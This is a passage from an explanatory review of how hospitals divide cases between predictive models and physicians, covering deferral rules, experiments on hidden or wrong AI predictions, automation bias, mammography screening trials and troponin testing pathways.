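Deferral can also pass on physicians' biases when the rule is based on their average performance across patient groups. Suppose physicians treat 80% of infected patients who speak their language, 60% of infected patients who need an interpreter, and 20% of uninfected patients in both groups. If needless treatment has a harm of 1 and needed treatment a benefit of 9, such a rule would defer patients with risks up to about 23%. At a risk of 21%, treating everyone would have an expected gain of 1.1 per patient. Deferral would raise this to about 1.35 for patients who speak the physician's language but lower it to 0.98 for those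 who need an interpreter.

Developers can detect this problem if they know which patients were infected and have enough records from both groups. They can then defer fewer patients from the group that physicians treat less well. But if the record of who was infected is a physician's diagnosis, an infection the physician missed counts as a correct negative, and the rule will learn to defer to physicians most where their bias is worst.

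CoDoC's results suggest that a deferral rule can sometimes favour the better decision-maker without data on a patient's group. The mammography model had much lower specificity than radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women to clinicians even though it had no information on age, apparently because the model's scores for them fell more often in the range where clinicians did better. Deferral recovered much of the lost specificity, but radiologists alone were still at least as good for these women.

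### Physicians who decide as they did before

All of these simulations assume that physicians would make the same decisions under the rule as they did without it. The Danish physicians did not know that a model's predictions for some of their patients were uncertain. The British readers saw every mammogram, not a selection made by CoDoC. One of Sun and colleagues' datasets included real readings that radiologists made with the model's advice, but those radiologists had not been told that a system had deferred the case to them.

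Ribers and Ullrich expect that physicians might change their behaviour. Some might stop sending samples to the laboratory to keep control of the decision, while others might send more and let the model decide. Physicians might examine deferred patients more carefully because they know the decision is theirs, or do fewer tests in the clinic because they expect the model to decide. Being told that a model is uncertain could also affect their judgement, which Jabbour and colleagues tested in an experiment with clinicians.

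In the Danish data, physicians immediately prescribed antibiotics to about 30% of uninfected patients in the middle range. If deferral made physicians more cautious about missing an infection and that share rose to 41%, the extra prescriptions would offset the entire reduction in overprescribing.

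## How physicians decide after the model defers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, found that telling clinicians that a model has deferred changes how they decide. Clinicians were about as accurate as they were without a model, but they made different errors.

### An experiment with hidden predictions

The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners and the rest were physicians. They reviewed written cases online. The cases were based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately, and included each patient's history, examination, blood tests and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing,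 then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true causes.

A model had made 135 predictions, one for each possible cause in each patient. The researchers picked out 28 with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%. Every clinician assessed three patients without the model and then six with it. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions, while another group of 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad ones. Because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose these 28, the experiment measures the effect of hiding bad predictions when software can find them almost perfectly, which no real detector can do.

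The table gives the results for those 28 predictions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Without the model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Missed, among patients with the condition | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Wrongly diagnosed, among patients without it | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
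| Correct treatment decisions | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy but only about half of the lost treatment accuracy. The study's abstract also reports an 18% increase in missed diagnoses and a 35% increase in missed treatments compared with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. It must also be relative, since a rise of 35 percentage points would have lowered treatment accuracy by much more than six points. The other treatment results suggest that clinicians missed roughly a third of the needed treatments without the model and about 45% when it deferred.

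The model still helped overall. On the 107 good predictions, which both groups saw, accuracy rose from 80% without the model to 85% or 86% with it. Averaged over all 135 predictions, showing every prediction would raise accuracy by about 2 points, and hiding the 28 bad ones would raise it by about 4. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". That fairly describes the comparison with no AI, but deferral did remove errors compared with showing the wrong predictions.

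### Why silence may count as a negative finding

When the model deferred, clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer. They may have become worse at telling the patients apart, or they may have begun to demand stronger evidence before making a diagnosis. Signal detection theory separates the two with the measure

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *h* is the share of patients with a condition whom clinicians diagnose with it, *f* is the share of patients without it whom they diagnose, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A value of zero means that clinicians can't distinguish the two groups. The percentages in the table give a *d*′ of 0.89 without the model, 0.33 with wrong predictions shown and 0.91 with predictions hidden. The intervals are wide, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that wrong predictions impaired clinicians'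 judgement while deferral only made them more reluctant to diagnose.

How much this reluctance matters depends on the harms. If clinicians treat everyone they diagnose, the message changes the expected gain per patient by

0.06(1 − *p*)*H* − 0.07*pB*,

because it prevents 6 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients without the condition and causes 7 missed ones per 100 patients with it. If *H* and *B* are equal, the message does slight good at risks below 46% and slight harm above. If the benefit of needed treatment is nine times the harm of needless treatment, the message does harm at any risk above about 9%, which includes every patient above the 10% treatment threshold.

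Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether it was present. They may also have thought more readily of conditions for which they could see a score, such as heart failure when the screen showed a high score for it and nothing for pneumonia. Finally, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without the model), and may have switched to a slower kind of reasoning that some research associates with more diagnostic errors.

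The last explanation fits the results least well. More errors of reasoning should have lowered *d*′, and the median time to complete the survey differed by only a minute between the two groups. The other two explanations both predict the observed shift towards "no". The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Hiding wrong predictions prevents errors of commission but may cause some errors of omission.

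In a working hospital, a model's deferral might also be evidence about the patient's risk. Suppose the model defers whenever the estimated risk of infection is between 3% and 31%. A physician who knows this rule can infer that the estimate is in that range and would be right to consider it. But if the model defers because the patient's record is unlike the training data, the deferral gives no information about the risk. If the hospital uses the same message for both reasons, physicians may wrongly infer that an atypical patient's estimated risk is between 3% and 31%.

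The experiment can't show how well clinicians do with atypical patients or borderline risks, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide based on whether they were wrong, regardless of the type of patient. Clinicians may also behave differently with a real patient than in a 20-minute online survey.

### How the wording of the message matters

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on deferral messages outside medicine. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its own prediction was right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and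 20 with both.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral note made people concentrate harder. When participants saw the model's prediction as well as the note, the published averages imply that their accuracy was about 59%, so adding the prediction removed most of the gain.

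The predictions did harm because the wrong ones influenced people more than the right ones. Showing the prediction without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it classified correctly, so a correct prediction could change few answers. On the photographs it got wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway.

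Some of this probably applies to medicine. A radiologist and a model that look at the same X-ray may well struggle with the same images. If so, the model's wrong predictions will come when the radiologist is least sure. The two should have fewer difficult cases in common when the physician has examined the patient. On the Toronto ward, for instance, the model mostly flagged different patients from the ones clinicians worried about.

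The benefit of the deferral note is less likely to extend to physicians. Clinicians in the respiratory study were no more accurate when the model deferred than when they had no model. They saw predictions for some conditions and not others, so a missing prediction could have made one diagnosis look less likely than another. This could not happen in Bondi's study, where participants had a single question with or without a prediction. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral note, but the combined effect of the messages was somewhat different for them.

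### When the prediction stays on the screen

The usual alternative to deferral is to show every prediction and rely on the physician to reject the bad ones. Older experiments cast doubt on physicians' ability to do this. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

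Recent trials with language models have found the same tendency even in physicians trained in the technology. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

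If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. A tool that was wrong in one case out of ten would then cause an average loss of about 3 points, assuming physicians relied on it to the same extent. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Explanations don't reliably protect physicians from wrong AI advice. A randomised study by Jabbour's group found that biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect (reviewed in *AI Consilium*, 2026). Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw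 a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the sources themselves, those who were already wavering may have been more likely to find support. Even so, a confident prediction about an atypical patient could mislead physicians in the same way if it came with references to patients who only seemed similar.

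In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing a language model's output. When that output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the model's reasoning did not help. The estimated odds ratio is 46, with an interval from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is unknown. An unchanged answer may also mean that the physician resisted bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, which would be a particular problem with patients unlike any the physician has treated.

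Experiments with many planted errors exaggerate how often automation bias causes harm in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and they adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that physicians' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although it could have influenced them in ways their notes didn't show. Automation bias may therefore be rare across all patients but still common among those for whom the model is wrong, the patients a deferral rule is meant to find.

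### Advice about switching antibiotics

Often, no correct answer exists against which to judge the physician or the software. For example, hospital patients with serious infections usually start on intravenous antibiotics, and a physician later has to decide whether to switch them to tablets. Switching early spares the patient a drip and may shorten the stay, but switching too early risks a relapse. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested how AI advice affects this decision. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals, a third of them specialists in infectious diseases, assessed 12 written cases, some with only the usual information and some with an AI recommendation and its explanation.

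Many decisions were the same with and without the advice, and they took the same amount of time. Clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect recommendations. When the advice made a difference, it made clinicians less likely to switch, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). If half of clinicians would otherwise have switched in a given case, the advice would reduce that share to about 12% (95% interval 3% to 33%). Clinicians opened the explanations only 9% of the time.

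The result suggests that physicians used the software selectively rather than deferring to it in general. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, Danish general practitioners gave too little weight to negative AI results, which would have justified withholding an antibiotic. In both studies, physicians responded less to advice to reduce treatment. This may be because an undertreated patient can come back worse within days, while the harm from an unnecessary prescription or an extra day on a drip is harder to see. Neither study tested this explanation.

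If it is correct, a risk estimate just above the threshold would persuade physicians to treat in borderline cases, but many would still treat if the estimate were just below it. In the respiratory experiment, physicians shifted towards less treatment instead, but the model had given no advice on the conditions in question.

### Receiving only the hard cases

A deferral rule may greatly change which patients a physician sees. Bondi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how people perform on deferred cases. Volunteers who had labelled the whole photograph collection were right 96% of the time, whereas participants who saw only deferred photographs were right about 56% to 62% of the time, depending on the message. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of losing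 the easy cases. It does show that a hospital shouldn't expect physicians' overall accuracy to hold for deferred cases.

Cases that are hard for a model are not always hard for physicians. In the Danish study of urinary infections, physicians' error rate was 33% in the middle range of predicted risk and about 31% overall, because they also made many errors at the extremes. By this measure, a Danish physician who saw only the middle-range patients would find them barely harder than usual.

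The effect on workload is mostly conjecture. Suppose a clinic has 50 easy patients who take 4 minutes each and 50 hard ones who take 8, for a total of 600 minutes of the physician's time. If a model takes over the easy patients, the hard ones still take 400 minutes, so halving the number of patients saves only a third of the time. If the clinic fills the freed time with more deferred patients, the physician will see 75 hard cases in a row. Radiologists' accuracy already falls over a normal day, and a day of hard cases might make it fall faster, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

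Losing the easy cases to the model could also distort a physician's sense of how common a disease is. If 10% of all patients have the disease, a finding that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it raises the risk to 31%. If 30% of deferred patients have the disease, the same finding raises their risk to 63%. A physician who still assumes the 10% rate would underestimate the risk in deferred patients, and one who has adjusted to the 30% rate might overestimate the risk on returning to an ordinary clinic. Whether physicians make these mistakes after deferral is an open question. Regular reports on how many deferred patients turned out to have the disease might prevent them.

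Concerns about skill are even more speculative. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports a concern, based on viewpoint articles and surveys, that trainees who get answers from language models may lose the ability to form their own list of possible diagnoses. Deferral could have the opposite effect on experienced physicians by giving them more practice with difficult patients. But a trainee has to see many ordinary cases of pneumonia to recognise an odd one, and a rule that automates the ordinary cases would deprive trainees of that experience. Hospitals could reduce this risk by sending a small random share of the clear cases to physicians, which would also let them keep comparing physicians with the model.

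### Hiding the estimate, qualifying it or asking the physician first

Hiding an estimate is most justified when the estimate is probably wrong. In both deferral experiments, people decided better without a bad prediction than with one. The message should probably do more than report that the model defers. It could add, for example, that the patient's record is too unusual for an estimate and that pneumonia remains possible. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might keep clinicians from overlooking deferred conditions. No comparable experiment has tested either this training or a more explicit message.

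Hiding a well-calibrated estimate near the decision threshold can lead to worse decisions because the physician can't combine it with information the model lacks. These experiments didn't measure that harm. Suppose a patient has an 11% risk of infection, the treatment threshold is 10%, and the physician makes a reassuring observation that is four times as common in uninfected patients as in infected ones. A physician who sees the estimate would lower it to 3% and could withhold treatment. One who doesn't see it and guesses that the risk is 40% would lower that guess only to 14% and would treat. A sensible design might hide estimates for patients with rare data and show them for borderline risks, but no one has yet compared this with a single policy for both.

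Software that shows an uncertain estimate can also show how far to trust that estimate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

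This is the best evidence that warnings on individual cases can help, but it probably shows them at their most effective. Comparison with other models may easily reveal an error that a researcher has inserted, but it may miss a model's own errors if the other models share them, as happened with the 50 networks in the 2021 experiment on chronic illness. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which one helped. In Bondi and colleagues' study, people did worse when they saw a prediction with the deferral note than when they saw the note alone. But that prediction was only "animal" or "no animal" from a model that was right half the time, which is much less useful than a calibrated probability.

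Physicians can abandon a correct judgement even when they commit to it before seeing the model's, as the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes did. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that gave its opinion either before or after theirs and then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps they scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

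That advantage may not apply to deferred cases. The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who had its help, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped them. A deferral rule selects patients for whom the model is expected to do worse than the physician, so being drawn towards the model's answer for those patients would usually do harm.

The physician's opinion can also influence the AI. When the physicians went first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore keep the physician's answer out of the model's input. A conventional prediction model with fixed inputs doesn't have this problem unless one of the inputs is the physician's judgement, as in the thrombosis models.

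Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they assessed it before seeing the model's estimate, though this difference could be due to chance. Assessing cases first would give the hospital a record of the physicians' independent judgments. With enough of these records and the patients' eventual diagnoses, the hospital could check whether its physicians do better than the model on the cases the model defers to them.

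## How hospitals and screening programmes divide the cases

A hospital that wants software and physicians to share cases has to decide whether the software or the physician reviews a case first, whether the physician sees the software's result, and who is responsible for the decision. Hospitals and screening programmes have used or studied four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees what, and in which order | Who answers for the result |
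|---|---|---|
| The model settles the extremes | The model sorts every case, and physicians see only those in the middle | Physicians for the middle, the hospital or programme for the rest |
| Extra physicians read the highest-risk cases | The model scores every case, one physician reads each, and a second reads those with top scores | The physicians |
| A further test settles the middle | A blood test or model sorts the patients, and those in the middle have another test | The treating physician |
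| A formula combines two estimates for everyone | The physician and the model each estimate the risk, and the physician sees the combined figure | The treating physician |

### Two ways to divide mammograms

In German breast screening, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that added software to this process at 12 sites. The software scored each examination from 0 to 1, labelled the 57% with the lowest scores "normal", prepared an alert for the 1.5% with the highest, and made no prediction for the rest.

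In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. Forming an opinion first limits automation bias, but the "normal" label was visible in the list of cases from the start. Radiologists still read every mammogram and made every recall decision, so the model had less authority than it would if it decided the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases alone.

MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish sites, used software scores to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. One radiologist read each mammogram scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one with the top score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

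*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's detection rates and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

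| | PRAIM, with software | PRAIM, without | MASAI, with software | MASAI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | – | – | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings per woman | at least 2 | at least 2 | 1.15 | 2.07 |

Both studies concern images, so the results say little about physicians who have examined a patient and know something the model doesn't.

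### What the German figures depend on

The PRAIM rates in the table are statistically adjusted because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some read the "normal" ones with it and then switched to their usual program for the others, partly because the new program at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4.

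The researchers reweighted the examinations so that both groups had the same mix of radiologists and software labels. This changed the software group's recall rate from higher than the other group's to slightly lower, presumably because the radiologists who used the software most also tended to recall more women. Simulations and a placebo analysis support the adjustment, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

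The alert accounts for much of the gain in detection. It appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would have been missed without the alert, though the other radiologist might have noticed some of them. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and the researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

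About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that software labelled "normal". In the group with software, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this label and found 20 cancers. Leaving these cases to the software would have avoided about 94 needless recalls for each cancer missed. The researchers calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without software and recalls 15.0% lower, with 56.7% fewer readings. Reading time would have fallen by less, about 43%, because radiologists already spent an average of 39 seconds on a "normal" examination and 67 seconds on any other.

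The count of 20 missed cancers may be too low. When radiologists did not use the program that displayed the software's label, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. When they did use it, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms labelled normal, which would be a form of automation bias. They may also have moved the more doubtful ones to their usual program. Chance could explain some of the difference too, because the numbers are small.

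### A second reader for the highest scores

MASAI needed no such adjustment. Radiologists in the software group found 76 more cancers than those in the comparison group and recalled 83 more women, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. They also made 44.2% fewer readings, or about 181 for each cancer found, compared with about 419 in the comparison group. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from that of assigning second readers by score.

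Interval cancers are a better test of whether single reading missed cancers. The rate in the software group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result was within their limit, but the trial did not establish that the software group had fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the software group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

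The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. Radiologists had found 76 more cancers at screening in the software group, so most of these extra cancers would not have been found within two years without the software. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused illness, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. Sensitivity can't distinguish these two kinds of cancer, because it rises with every extra cancer found.

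In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade. But overdiagnosis would also produce small cancers that had not spread. Comparing advanced cancers in the two groups over a longer period would be more persuasive.

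Assigning second readers by score can't help a woman whose cancer the software misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* retrospectively examined scores from versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model (MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara). Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55% of interval cancers.

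Another design has radiologists review a case again when their reading differs from the software's result. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, used software as an additional reader after two radiologists. It flagged mammograms for further review, which could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the software's results, and mammograms with a high score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This design takes more of the radiologists' time than MASAI's rule, but the software can't influence their first reading.

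### A further test for patients in the middle

Another measurement may help a patient at intermediate risk more than another opinion would. For example, in the 0/1-hour pathway for suspected heart attacks, emergency department staff measure troponin when the patient arrives and again an hour later. Patients with very low, stable levels can usually go home, and those with high or rapidly rising levels need treatment for a probable heart attack. The others stay for observation.

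According to *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, the zone contains 25% to 30% of patients, and about 20% of those have an acute coronary syndrome. If the troponin of a patient in the zone has not changed after three hours, guidelines recommend sending the patient home with an appointment for a heart scan or exercise test. The review describes a cut-off for the three-hour measurement that would clear about half of the patients in the zone, but about 5% of those it cleared had a heart attack. That is more than twice the 2% risk at which physicians generally consider testing justified.

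CoDE-ACS is designed to shrink the middle group by combining the troponin level with age, sex, time since symptoms began, the electrocardiogram, kidney function and several other measurements. It gives a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 Scottish patients (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, 2023). A score below 3 counts as low probability and a score of 61 or more as high. Patients with scores in between have a second troponin test, and the software then calculates a new score.

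The cut-offs are far from symmetrical around 50%, because missing a heart attack does much more harm than testing a patient who isn't having one. A patient with a 5% probability of a heart attack stays for another test, while one with a 65% probability counts as a likely case.

The researchers tested CoDE-ACS on 10,286 patients in six countries, 13% of whom had a heart attack. On arrival, 61% had low scores, 29% intermediate and 10% high. After the second test, only 13% still had intermediate scores. About 0.4% of the patients with low scores had a heart attack. A rule that used a fixed troponin threshold and did not clear recent arrivals or patients with abnormal electrocardiograms cleared only 27% of patients on arrival.

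The published figures imply that about 13% of the patients who were still intermediate after both tests had a heart attack, the same rate as among all patients at the start. The tests had ruled a heart attack in or out for most of the other patients but gave the physician little information about this group.

Doudesis and colleagues found that 2.8% of intermediate patients died of heart disease within a year, compared with 0.3% of those with low scores and 4.2% of those with high scores. The intermediate group's risk was therefore much closer to the high group's. But physicians had treated these patients without the score, so the study can't show whether using it would save lives. *Acute coronary syndromes*, a later review, adds that the 0/1-hour pathway was slightly better than CoDE-ACS at clearing only patients who had no heart attack, and calls for further independent tests.

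The Scottish HiSTORIC trial tested a simpler pathway in practice by introducing early troponin testing at different hospitals at different times. *Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports separate results for 14,193 patients whose first troponin level was neither very low nor above the normal limit. After the change, their average stay fell from 15.8 to 11.0 hours, and the share who went home directly from the emergency department rose from 36% to 55%. Among those who went home, the rate of heart attack or cardiac death within a year fell from 3.4% to 2.4%.

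The lower rate suggests that physicians became better at choosing whom to discharge, even though they discharged more people. The rate leaves out the patients who stayed in hospital, so it does not show that the middle group as a whole did better.

Faster testing doesn't always get patients home sooner. In August 2026, researchers presented PRESC1SE-MI, a comparison of the 0/1-hour pathway with one that repeats the test after three hours. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, reports that among 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals, deaths and new heart attacks within 30 days were about equally common under the two pathways (1.1% and 1.2%). The faster pathway did not shorten stays or increase direct discharges. Patients may lose the time saved by an earlier result if they then wait for a bed, a scan or a physician.

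Prevention guidelines also define a middle group. The 2018 American cholesterol guideline called a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 5% to just under 7.5% borderline and one of 7.5% to just under 20% intermediate. If the physician and patient were unsure about a statin, it suggested a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries. A score of zero was a reason to wait, unless the person smoked, had diabetes or had a strong family history, and a score of 100 or more favoured treatment. Cohort studies had shown how people in the middle group fared at different calcium scores, but no randomised trial had shown that the scan prevented heart attacks.

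Such categories depend on the equation used to calculate the risk. The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations give most people lower risks than the Pooled Cohort Equations, for which the 2018 cut-offs were chosen. A patient could therefore move from intermediate to borderline risk because a clinic changed its calculator. When a guideline committee adopts new equations, it has to reconsider the cut-offs too.

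Breast screening programmes can also offer a further test to women whom radiologists have cleared. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that invited women with a negative mammogram but a software score in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no MRI scan. The main outcome is advanced cancer within 27 months, which is a more direct measure of the scan's benefit than the number of cancers found.

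### Combining the physician's estimate with the model's

The remaining arrangement combines clinicians' judgement with the model's prediction and defers no patients. Dean, Orfanoudaki, Soroush Saghafian of Harvard and colleagues did this for readmission after an organ transplant in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*. They had records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at Mayo Clinic Arizona, and 23% of the patients had returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

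To build the combined model, the researchers first trained an ordinary machine-learning model on the records. Next, 38 clinicians read the records of 83 of the patients and gave 125 estimates of readmission risk. The researchers fitted a linear formula to these estimates, using six facts such as age, weight for height and average blood glucose, and used it to calculate what a clinician would probably have estimated for each of the 1,537 patients. Finally, they retrained the machine-learning model with this simulated estimate as an extra input.

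The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.840, the combined model 0.864, and the simulated clinician only 0.571. Dean and colleagues conclude that human judgement can improve even a much more accurate model.

Their explanation is that the clinician's estimate helps if it differs from the model's in a useful way. Let *e* be the model's error for a patient (the outcome minus the prediction) and *r* the part of the clinician's estimate that the model could not have reproduced from the record. If both models are linear, a standard result in regression gives

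reduction in mean squared error = *ρ*² × the model's mean squared error,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *e* and *r*. With a correlation of 0.2, the error falls by 4%. If the clinician and the model always agree, *r* is zero and adding the clinician's estimate changes nothing, however accurate it is. But disagreement alone isn't enough. A clinician who guessed at random would differ from the model a great deal, and *ρ* would still be about zero.

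Dean and colleagues use theorems and a simulation to support the claim that the gain is largest where clinician and algorithm disagree. In the survey, however, the clinician's estimate differed from the model's in the right direction in only about a quarter of cases. Before seeing the model's prediction, clinicians gave a higher risk than the model in 7 of 24 estimates for patients who were readmitted, and a lower risk in 23 of 101 estimates for patients who were not.

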